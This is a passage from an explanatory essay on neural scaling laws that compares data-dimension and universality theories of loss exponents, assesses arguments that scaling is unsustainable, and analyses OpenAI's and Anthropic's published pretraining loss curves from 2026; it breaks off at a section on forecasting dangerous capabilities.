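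The existing results on TinyStories and Wikipedia are not enough to choose between the two explanations. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's dimensions for the two kinds of text, 23 and 32, give 4/d values of 0.17 and 0.13, which are almost as close to the exponents Cagnetta's team measured as the team's own predictions are. But other choices of layer, estimator or smoothness would have given much worse matches, and nobody made these choices beforehand. A fair comparison would need more varied texts, perhaps including Barkeshli's simplified languages, and would measure γ, κ and d by fixed procedures before fitting the learning curves.

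## The claim that exponents do not depend on the data

The dimension theory and the theories based on text statistics agree that the data set the exponent. Liu and Gore reject this for today's language models. They argue that three mechanisms common to all large transformers fix the exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients. They call this hypothesis neural scaling universality, after the finding in physics that very different materials can share the same exponents. Their formula for the loss is

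L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ.

Here τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rate (the step size) over all training steps. The width m is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and the depth ℓ is the number of layers. The three values of c are coefficients.

These exponents imply a model-size exponent of 1/3 for any text, which equals 4/d only when d is 12. If the data had fewer than 12 dimensions, 1/3 would be below Sharma and Kaplan's minimum of 4/d. If the data had more, 1/3 would be above the minimum, but dimension would no longer explain the exponent.

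### Training time and the softmax

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Confident predictions therefore need widely spread logits. If only two tokens are plausible, a gap of 2 between their logits gives probabilities of 88% and 12%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and 0.7%.

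In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a power law from this property. They trained a one-layer student to imitate a teacher whose probabilities were sharply peaked. The student's weights soon pointed in the same direction as the teacher's, and then mostly grew. Let σ be the spread of the student's logits. When one option is clearly ahead, the student's remaining error is exponentially small, so most of the loss comes from inputs on which the top two options are nearly tied. An input counts as nearly tied if the gap between its top two logits, in units of σ, is below about 1/σ. If the data include near-ties of every closeness, the share of such inputs is proportional to 1/σ, and so is the loss.

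Gradient descent increases σ at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/σ². Solving dσ/dτ ∝ 1/σ² gives σ ∝ τ^(1/3), and therefore

loss ∝ 1/τ^(1/3).

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training. The dimension of the data appears nowhere in the derivation.

The result holds only while σ is large but still well below the teacher's spread. With flatter targets, the loss falls much faster. To check whether text is peaked enough, Liu and colleagues used Hoffmann's irreducible loss of 1.69 as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Normally distributed logits with that entropy would have a spread of 6.87, and the peaked regime starts at about 4.55. A power law would have only the narrow range between these two values, although the average includes many positions where the next token is almost certain.

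A later paper, *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), places the bottleneck in attention, which also uses a softmax, to decide how much weight to give each earlier token. It found that late in the training of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the logits in some attention heads were still growing roughly as τ^(1/3), while the output logits were not. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore also trained a smaller model to match another model's logits directly, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The loss still approached an exponent of 1/3. This supports the general mechanism, but it also means that we can't tell which softmax is responsible from an exponent of 1/3 alone.

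*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) extended the original one-layer analysis to include the random noise of gradient descent, and again found an exponent of 1/3. Correlations among the inputs changed the early part of the curve but not the final slope. However, Kühn et al. warn that noisy labels can hide the power law, and the labels in text are noisy.

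Their analysis also shows that the learning-rate schedule matters. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, τ grows only as the square root of that number. The loss then falls with an exponent of 1/6 in the number of steps, and the classification error rate falls with an exponent of 5/12. So even when an exponent is fixed in τ, the corresponding exponent in the amount of data can still depend on the schedule.

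### Width and overlapping features

A model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and perhaps many more concepts. It can give them vectors that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Because of the overlap, activating one feature partly activates others, which is called interference. In a model of width m, the squared overlaps between a vector of length 1 and m perpendicular directions add up to 1, so the typical squared overlap is 1/m. If interference causes the loss, the loss is proportional to 1/m.

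In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with a small network that compressed up to 10,240 features into m numbers, then reconstructed them. They controlled how many features the network represented by making the weights shrink or grow during training. When it represented nearly all of them, the width exponent stayed close to 1, whether the feature frequencies fell linearly, exponentially or as a moderate power law.

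The exponent did depend on the data outside this regime. When the network represented only the most common features, frequencies proportional to 1/k^a gave an exponent of about a − 1, much as in the theories based on Zipf distributions. Even with strong superposition, the exponent became 2(a − 1) once a exceeded 1.5. For tokens in text, a is about 1, which is within the range where the exponent is constant. It is unknown whether the frequencies of more abstract features fall off as slowly.

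In four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between the output vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. But wider models were usually deeper too, so this exponent does not measure the effect of width alone.

### Depth and averaging

Each transformer layer adds an update to the numbers that represent a token. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that most layers make similar corrections with independent errors. Averaging the independent errors of ℓ layers leaves a squared error proportional to 1/ℓ, just as averaging repeated measurements does. If the layers instead followed a smooth path in small steps, the loss of a fully trained model should fall as 1/ℓ³.

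In Pythia models, the middle layers made updates of similar size, and these updates were smaller in deeper models. Consecutive updates pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which fits averaging better than a smooth path.

Liu and colleagues also trained students with 6 to 48 layers to imitate 128-layer teachers. When each layer of the teacher had its own random weights, the depth exponent was close to 1. When the teacher repeated one layer, the exponent rose to about 3 with enough training. The depth exponent therefore depends on the function to be learned. Applying the value of 1 to language assumes that predicting text resembles imitating the first kind of teacher, and the evidence for this is indirect.

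### Deriving one third and one sixth

A large transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. Doubling both width and depth multiplies N by eight and halves both terms in the loss, so

α_N = 1/3.

This assumes that width and depth grow in proportion. If a developer increased only the width, the width term would fall as 1/N^(1/2), but the depth term would stay the same and eventually dominate. The ratio of width to depth that minimises c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ at a fixed N is c_m/(2c_ℓ), or about 64 with the coefficients Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla experiments. Any ratio from about 20 to 180 keeps the reducible loss within 5% of its minimum, which agrees with Kaplan's finding that shape has little effect.

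Developers usually train language models on each token once. If they keep the batch size and the shape of the learning-rate schedule the same, D is proportional to τ, and α_D is also 1/3. The rule for splitting compute then gives

1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D = 3 + 3, so α_C = 1/6.

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 64 times the compute, with model size and data growing by the same factor. At the best split of compute, limited training contributes half of the reducible loss, limited width a third, and limited depth a sixth.

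Liu and Gore infer that the number of training steps, rather than the supply of new text, mainly limits pretraining. Once a data set is large and diverse enough, repeating it could keep lowering the loss. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, by contrast, a model needs more text to distinguish weak long-range correlations from chance, and repeating the same text would not provide the additional evidence.

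### Fits to three model families

Liu and Gore tested their formula on Pythia, on the Chinchilla experiments and on Farseer, a later set of scaling experiments. In their main fits they fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients and E. The curves follow the data closely, but an adjustable E lets several exponents fit over a limited range. They also ran fits with free exponents, which test the theory better.

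| Models | Data used | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Four models | Training time: 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 points | Width: 0.87 ± 0.06; depth: 0.97 ± 0.20; data: 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 points | Model size: 0.30 ± 0.01; data: 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Most of these values are close to the predictions. The Farseer model-size exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3, and the Chinchilla width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. Pythia provides little evidence about width and depth, because Liu and Gore left out the two smallest models and fitted three constants to the remaining six, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

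They excluded the ten Chinchilla points with the least training data and the 80 Farseer points with the highest loss because they considered those models undertrained. This is reasonable in principle, since the theory describes late training. But they chose the cut-offs that minimised the uncertainty of the fixed-exponent fits. This favours points that agree with the assumed exponents, and the free fits used the same selection.

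The Chinchilla data exponent shows how much such choices matter. Hoffmann's original fit gave 0.28 and Besiroglu's refit gave 0.37, on either side of 1/3. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.30 in their study of depth, and Liu and Gore obtained 0.34. All four estimates come from largely the same training runs, yet they differ by several times the errors quoted in the last two fits. A theory that predicted 0.30 or 0.36 would have agreed with these estimates about as well as one that predicts 1/3.

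A more serious gap is that none of these fits compares models that differ only in their training data. The three families were trained on broad collections of text, and if those collections have similar dimensions, the dimension theory would also predict their similar exponents.

### Evidence that exponents can change

When Barkeshli and colleagues changed the data from random walks to web text, the model-size exponent halved. Random walks on a network may be too unlike language for Liu and Gore's mechanisms to apply, but the exponent for web text also seemed to depend on the training method. However, text generated by a two-layer transformer had the same model-size exponent as real web text, which favours universality.

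Published exponents also differ between modalities, for example 0.24 for video and 0.38 for mathematics. Bahri and colleagues changed the data exponent of an image classifier by adding noise to its images. Liu and Gore limit their claim to language models, so image results do not refute it directly. But image classifiers also use a softmax and have sharply peaked labels, so the argument about training time should apply to those trained on fresh examples.

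Feature learning can also change exponents. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analysed a model that either keeps its initial features or adapts them during training. Adapting them improved the exponents for training time and compute on hard tasks, where the initial features suit the target badly, but made little difference on easier ones. In that model, the exponent depends on both the task and whether the network adapts its features.

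*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reviews more recent results, which are mixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that building the right physical symmetries into networks that model atomic forces changed the exponents for model size, data and compute. Ramani and Jain changed the model-size exponent of a simple regression model by rescaling its optimizer's steps. But Bansal and colleagues found that data exponents stayed stable under several changes to training. Volkova and colleagues got more stable forecasts for language models when they gave different optimizers the same exponents and adjusted only how efficiently each one used its resources. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer optimizer that seems to speed up training by a constant factor. For language models, then, the evidence mostly suggests that the optimizer changes the coefficient rather than the exponent.

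*Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed in theory that discarding the least useful examples can make error fall faster than any power of the number kept, provided that the ranking of examples is good enough. It also found better-than-power-law scaling for image classifiers. If careful selection does the same for text, developers can partly choose the data exponent, whereas if universality holds, selection can only lower the coefficient.

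### Can poor fits explain the differences?

Defenders of universality can attribute many apparent differences to the irreducible loss. Suppose that two kinds of text each have a reducible loss of 0.4 that falls as 1/D^(1/3), but one has an irreducible loss of 0.4 and the other 1.6. The reducible part is half of the total loss in the first case and a fifth in the second, so the running exponents are 0.17 and 0.07. A researcher who fitted straight lines to the total loss would conclude that the more predictable text had a larger exponent, when only the irreducible loss differed. This could explain why Havrilla and Liao's simple stories scaled faster than web pages. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* similarly shows how a true exponent of 1/3 can look like one between 0.05 and 0.10, which includes most of Kaplan's values.

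In the other part of the reply, Liu and Gore suggest that the exponents predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues, 0.14 to 0.19, describe undertrained models, whose output probabilities are still fairly flat. If so, the curve should steepen with more training. On TinyStories, however, the measured exponent fell slightly as the fit included larger data sets. This does not settle the matter, because a straight-line fit to the total loss would become flatter anyway as the loss approached E.

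This reply does not work for every result. Barkeshli's exponents differed even with an irreducible loss in the formula. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), adding an irreducible loss raised the compute exponent only from 0.044 to 0.065, far below 1/6. At 0.065, halving the reducible loss would take about 43,000 times the compute instead of 64. The fitted irreducible loss was about 0.99, and a higher one would have given a larger exponent. The same data fitted a curve whose exponent fell from 0.115 at small scales to 0.032 at large ones. As long as researchers have to estimate the irreducible loss and the exponent from the same curve, these fits cannot prove either side right.

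### Varying the dimension directly

A decisive test would change the dimension d of the data while keeping the architecture and training fixed, subtract a known irreducible loss, and check whether the exponent or the coefficient changes. Sharma and Kaplan ran almost exactly this test in their teacher–student experiments on small ReLU networks, where there was no irreducible loss to subtract. The exponent changed roughly in proportion to 1/d. Universality therefore cannot hold for all neural networks, though it could still hold for transformers with peaked outputs and many overlapping features.

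*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the test on attention. Its networks receive many inputs with numerical labels and have to predict the label for a new input. The researchers varied how quickly the variance of the inputs, and of the rule that produces the labels, declined from one direction to the next, which changes the spectrum of the data but not the number of dimensions.

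They compared ordinary attention, which uses a softmax, with linear attention, which does not. On an easy task, where the network only had to copy the label of a matching input, the depth exponent of linear attention depended on the spectrum. A single layer of softmax attention solved that task, so there was no power law to measure. On a harder task, where the network had to average the labels of the two most similar inputs, linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the loss above its floor fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every spectrum tested, but the floor and the coefficient changed with the spectrum.

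Universality predicts this pattern, but the design of the experiments makes it likely anyway. In the main experiments, every layer receives the same unchanged inputs and the network averages the layers' predictions, so independent errors must shrink as 1/ℓ. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs in more realistic versions, but they do not claim that the mechanism operates in full language models. They also did not test how depth interacts with width or data.

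A fuller test could generate artificial text from d hidden numbers per document, using a fixed teacher that gives sharply peaked probabilities for the next token. If each model also received the hidden numbers, the teacher's probabilities would give E exactly. Researchers could then train one family of transformers, growing width and depth together, on data with d = 6 and d = 24. For a teacher without special structure, the dimension theory predicts model-size exponents of about 0.67 and 0.17, while universality predicts 0.33 for both. If both kinds of error were present, their contributions to the loss would add, and the one that falls more slowly would eventually dominate, giving exponents of 0.33 for d = 6 and 0.17 for d = 24.

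## Diminishing returns, plateaus and the record since 2022

Small exponents mean that each improvement takes a large increase in scale, whatever determines the exponents. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Sauro Succi, Peter Coveney and Alex Hansen argue that the exponents of language models make further scaling unsustainable, and that any data set with more than 40 dimensions must have exponents this small. Returns do diminish steeply, but the dimension theory does not imply their claim about 40 dimensions.

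### The case that scaling is unsustainable

The argument builds on *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), in which Coveney and Succi pointed out that halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources when the exponent is 0.1. Succi and colleagues put the exponents of language models between 0.05 and 0.10 and compare them with those of numerical methods in physics. A typical method for solving an equation on a grid has an exponent of 2, so halving its error takes 1.4 times as many grid points. Random sampling has an exponent of 0.5, which physicists generally consider poor, and halving its error takes four times as many samples. Succi and colleagues accept that language models have not hit a "wall", meaning a point where more data makes a model worse, but they object to the resources that improvement requires, particularly energy.

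Critics replied that the small exponents come from fits that ignore the irreducible loss, and that subtracting it gives an exponent of about 1/3. Succi and colleagues call the irreducible loss a "pedestal" and give two reasons why subtracting it does not make scaling viable.

Irreducible loss is the loss that remains even when a model predicts perfectly. A model that predicts a fair coin perfectly gives heads a probability of one half and has a loss of 0.69. If another model has a loss of 0.70, its error is 0.01, and no amount of training could halve its loss. The error of a sound numerical method must vanish as resources grow, so an error that never vanishes usually means that the method is faulty. In Hoffmann's formula, the reducible loss is the error and it does vanish, so the remaining loss is not evidence of a faulty method.

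Succi and colleagues rely more on their other reason, that irreducible loss dominates in large models. If α is 1/3 and the irreducible loss is 1% of the loss at N = 1, the reducible and irreducible parts are equal when N is about a million, and the running exponent falls below 0.1 soon after. They conclude that the exponent of 1/3 is irrelevant to models of practical size. Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla data supports their claim about irreducible loss. In that fit, the two parts are equal at about 9 million parameters, and today's large models are thousands of times bigger.

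However, the rule that halving the loss takes 2^(1/α) times the resources fails for the running exponent, because the rule requires a constant exponent and the running exponent shrinks as the model grows. With a billion parameters and unlimited data, the refit gives a total loss of 2.17 and a running exponent of 0.06. No number of parameters would halve that loss to 1.09, because 1.82 of it is irreducible, yet applying the rule gives an answer of about 100,000 times as many parameters. A larger model can reduce only the remaining 0.36, and halving that part takes 7.3 times as many parameters.

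Returns still diminish steeply with the larger exponents. Halving both the size and data terms of the loss takes about 49 times as much compute, and halving them three times takes about 118,000 times as much. For Chinchilla, the first halving would lower the total loss by 4%, from 1.97 to 1.90.

An exponent cannot show whether that improvement is worth 49 times the compute. Small differences per token add up over a document, so reducing the loss by 0.08 per token makes the probability the model gives a typical 1,000-token text about 10^34 times higher. Succi and colleagues do not estimate the value of a lower loss or give figures for energy use, so their argument establishes diminishing returns but not unsustainability.

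### What a dimension above 40 implies

The claim about dimension comes from Sharma and Kaplan's formula, 4/d, which gives 0.1 for data with 40 dimensions. Succi and colleagues, who assume roughly 100 dimensions for language models, call 4/d a lower bound on the exponent but use it as if it were an upper bound. If the formula's assumptions hold, the exponent is at least 0.1 for data with 40 dimensions and at least 0.04 for data with 100, so an exponent of 0.34 is compatible with both.

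Showing that the exponent must be small would require a proof that no network can achieve an exponent above 4/d. Nakada and Imaizumi proved such a limit for the data exponent, but only for the hardest functions of a given smoothness. Sharma and Kaplan expect α to equal 4/d only for functions without special structure. Correctly stated, then, the claim is that if predicting text depends on more than 40 dimensions and has no special structure that a network can exploit, the exponent should be below 0.1.

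Neither condition is established for text. Final-layer estimates of text's dimension range from about 11 to over 90, so d may be well below 40. Structure can also matter a great deal. When Sharma and Kaplan summed three teachers with three inputs each, the measured dimension was about 9, but the exponent was nearly three times 4/d, or 4/9.

Succi and colleagues also take the theory as support for the exponents between 0.05 and 0.10, but the theory describes the reducible loss and those exponents describe the total loss. The theory also requires the dimension d to be the same for models of every size, yet calculating it as 4/α from the refitted formula's running exponents gives about 23 for a model with 10 million parameters and more than 130 for one with 10 billion.

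Their paper adds that rough functions should scale even more slowly. It proposes an exponent of 4h/d, where h measures how the function changes over short distances. A smooth function has an h of 1, while the velocity in a turbulent fluid has an h of about 1/3, which would give an exponent of about 0.013 at d = 100.

With the smoothness β equal to h, the general formula 2β/d gives 2h/d, half that value, because linear pieces have no advantage over constant ones on such a rough function. At h = 1 the two formulas still give 2/d and 4/d, and they agree only if the function is smooth enough for β to be 2. Roughness only lowers the minimum, and nobody has measured the roughness of the function that a language model learns.

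### Slow progress and true plateaus

A power law never levels off. With an exponent of 0.1, every doubling of the resource removes 7% of the remaining reducible loss. The curve soon looks flat on linear axes because 7% of a small remainder is very little. At a true plateau, further increases in the resource do not lower the loss.

In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, high-dimensional data should produce slow progress, not an early plateau. But it is hard to distinguish the two from a limited set of training runs. Consider two families of models, with N in millions of parameters:

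- Family A has a loss of 1.50 + 0.50/N^0.20.
- Family B has a loss of 1.55 + 0.45/N^0.24.

Between 1 million and 100 million parameters, the losses of families A and B differ by at most 0.007, a gap that ordinary variation between training runs could hide. Yet only family A ever reaches a loss of 1.52, at about 10 trillion parameters. Comparing the exponents alone would suggest that family B had better prospects, because its exponent is larger.

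### What can make a loss level off

Several causes can flatten a curve, and intrinsic dimension helps to predict only some of them.

| Cause | Effect on the loss | What would lower it further | Does d help to predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | The total approaches E | Nothing, for the same prediction task | No |
| Exhausted data | Larger models stop improving above E | More or better data | Only how fast more data would help |
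| Failed optimisation | The model does worse than its size allows | Better training | No |
| Thin extra dimensions | The loss keeps falling, but more slowly | More parameters and data | Yes, if measured at a fine enough scale |

The irreducible loss depends on how unpredictable the answers are, while d describes how the inputs vary. If a researcher randomly flips a tenth of the labels in a noise-free two-class task, the irreducible loss rises from 0 to 0.33, but d stays the same.

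When training data runs out, a larger model can lower the loss only to a floor set partly by the amount of data. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula puts the data term at 0.075, so enlarging the model alone can lower the total loss from 1.97 to about 1.89 at best. More text would lower that floor, and d sets a minimum rate at which it should fall. The height of the floor also depends on E and the coefficient B, which d does not determine.

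Failed optimisation can look the same on a graph, and it may be why the power law broke down in Sharma and Kaplan's noise-free tasks. A researcher can check for this by retraining the model at the bend with different settings. If the loss falls, neither the data nor the model's size was responsible.

Thin directions in the data, as in Sharma and Kaplan's pancake, cause a slowdown instead of a plateau. If the data have d wide directions and the thin ones are w times as wide, the slowdown starts at about (1/w)^d cells. If w is 0.1, that is 10,000 cells when d is 4 but 10^20 when d is 20, far more than the number of parameters in any language model.

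This makes a sudden slowdown from thin dimensions unlikely for language. With 20 wide directions, going from a billion cells to a trillion narrows each cell only from 35% to 25% of the full width, so only directions with widths in that range would start to matter. One additional dimension would reduce 4/d from 0.20 to 0.19, a change too small for any scaling experiment to detect. Halving the exponent would take 20 additional dimensions that start to matter at about the same scale. If their widths vary, the exponent should decline gradually.

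A researcher could in principle forecast such a decline by measuring d at finer and finer scales. But in 20 dimensions, detecting variations a quarter as wide as the data takes about 4^20, or a trillion, activations. Dimension is therefore most useful for predicting this cause when d is small, which is also when an extrapolation from small models takes the least compute to check.

### The loss curves of two developers

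OpenAI's recent models provide a real example of a flat curve that was not a plateau. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The figures are log-perplexities, another name for cross-entropy losses, on a fixed sample of code from OpenAI's own software that the models had not seen. They describe base models, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

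Anthropic followed in December by publishing loss values for its Claude models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, co-wrote both the dimension theory and the 2020 scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with those from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

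| Developer | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 0.250 |
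| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies use different test data and units, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict text better. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The loss fell by 26% from the first to the last model in OpenAI's list and by 28% in Anthropic's.

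METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses for 13 models by release date, leaving the unreleased model out of the fit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR's estimates range from about 4 to 10.

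Before 2026, the decline was less steady than the first line suggests. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, but o3's was only 0.008 below GPT-4's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had a similar loss. Later results show that the irreducible loss on this code is at most 0.732, so the loss in 2025 was not close to irreducible, although the curve might have suggested so at the time.

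The models also became more capable while their losses stayed nearly identical. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning, which a base model's loss does not reflect.

Anthropic's curve has a less obvious break. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year. It fell at about the same rate from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Opus 5.5 in September. The faster decline appears only with Fable 5.2 and three unreleased models, whose losses were 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. Including unreleased models can exaggerate an acceleration, because dating them by their release would place them later on the graph.

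### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Better algorithms are one likely reason. According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That threshold is about 170 times Chinchilla's training compute, but well below many outside estimates. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that amount.

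This weakens the prediction by Succi and colleagues that continued progress requires ever larger training runs, but it does not resolve their concern about energy. Kaplan still thinks compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total energy use can therefore rise even if its largest training run does not grow.

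Algorithmic progress alone does not explain the timing, since steady improvements would give a steady decline. A delayed scale-up would explain it better. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. Once the company could train larger models again, it could also use the computing capacity that had built up. gw calls the delayed scale-up the null hypothesis and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

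Anthropic's curve fits this explanation, because a company whose pretraining had not stalled would have no backlog to release. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes an update in which METR suggests that OpenAI's acceleration may look sharper partly because its loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon return to a slower decline. There is no sign of that slowdown yet in the unreleased model, whose loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

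Changes in the training data probably contributed too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of publicly known model designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times, close to the 49-fold increase in compute that halves the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla formula. These were small public experiments, and the balance between data and design may differ at the largest developers.

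Patel and Han used benchmarks because comparing losses on a fixed text is misleading when the training data change, a problem that affects OpenAI's curve. If its newer models trained on a larger share of code, or on code more like OpenAI's, their loss on the company's own software would fall faster than their loss on ordinary prose. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A better data mixture can improve a model in general, but OpenAI's single test set cannot separate general improvement from specialisation in code.

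The way OpenAI measured the loss could also distort the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. The sample of held-out code is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and may not represent code in general. But because OpenAI tested every model on the same sample, sampling error should affect the differences in loss between models less than the losses themselves.

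OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published losses may not correct for the change. Suppose that a piece of code has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 950 tokens, an equally good model has a loss of about 0.96 per token. Such a change, if uncorrected, could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

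METR found no matching acceleration in two broad capability indices. An artefact could explain this, but three METR researchers offer another explanation, Techkoll reports. Models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for example to reason step by step, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. That would explain why scores rose during OpenAI's flat period, so a later fall in the loss need not produce a break in the indices.

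A delay in scaling up seems to best explain the timing of OpenAI's acceleration, and better algorithms and data seem to explain much of how large the acceleration was. The evidence for the delay is circumstantial. OpenAI has not published the compute or data used for each model, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

### Why loss by date cannot test an exponent

An exponent relates the reducible loss to model size, data or compute, none of which can be determined from a release date. Calculating the exponent also requires the irreducible loss, E, on OpenAI's code. For hypothetical values of E, the table shows how much effective compute (actual compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) would be needed to lower the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. It uses two compute exponents, 0.18 from the refitted Chinchilla formula and 0.065 from *Logarithmic-time Schedules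 for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase if α_C = 0.18 | Increase if α_C = 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times | 74 times |
| 0.50 | 12 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.65 | 110 times | 490,000 times |

The same two losses are consistent with any increase from fivefold to nearly 500,000-fold. OpenAI's curve therefore cannot show whether the exponent is large or small, or whether it changed in February 2026.

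Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead. That graph would be more informative, but its slope would still not be the scaling exponent, because each new model also has a better design and better data. These improvements lower the coefficient, so the models lie on different curves. If compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor h, the slope of the reducible loss on a log-log plot suggests

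apparent exponent = α_C × (1 + log h/log g).

If α_C is 0.18 and each year compute doubles and efficiency quadruples, the apparent exponent is 0.54, three times the true one. If compute stays constant while efficiency grows, the loss still falls, and the apparent exponent is infinite.

A falling coefficient can therefore reduce loss quickly even when the exponent is small and fixed. If compute stays constant and efficiency grows fourfold a year, the reducible loss falls by 53% in three years. Without the efficiency gains, the same reduction would take 64 times the compute. Returns still diminish, since each further halving of the reducible loss takes another 49-fold increase in effective compute. But researchers can supply part of that increase through better methods, and no theory of the exponent, including 4/d, limits how fast they can do so.

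Some improvements may also change the exponent. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help more as training runs grow. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the advantage grew as a power of compute between those two scales, it would raise the compute exponent by about 11%, from 0.18 to 0.20. A large difference in efficiency between small and large runs can therefore correspond to a small change in the exponent. If newer model designs help more at larger scales, Patel and Han's small experiments may underestimate their value at the frontier.

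To find the exponent behind either company's curve, a researcher would need losses from several models of different sizes, trained with the same method on the same kind of data. Comparing such a family from before February 2026 with one from afterwards would show whether the slope had changed or only the coefficient. Measuring d in one model from each family would then test whether dimension was related to any change in slope.

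## Forecasting when models reach dangerous capabilities

Several AI developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, and some laws apply once a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. Safeguards take time to build, so developers and regulators want to know when such a model will arrive. A forecast based on the dimension of the data would have to predict the exponent from the dimension, the loss from the exponent, and the model's abilities from the loss. The first two steps magnify errors that are already large. The last step fails when training makes a model more capable without lowering its loss.

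### Thresholds for ability and for compute

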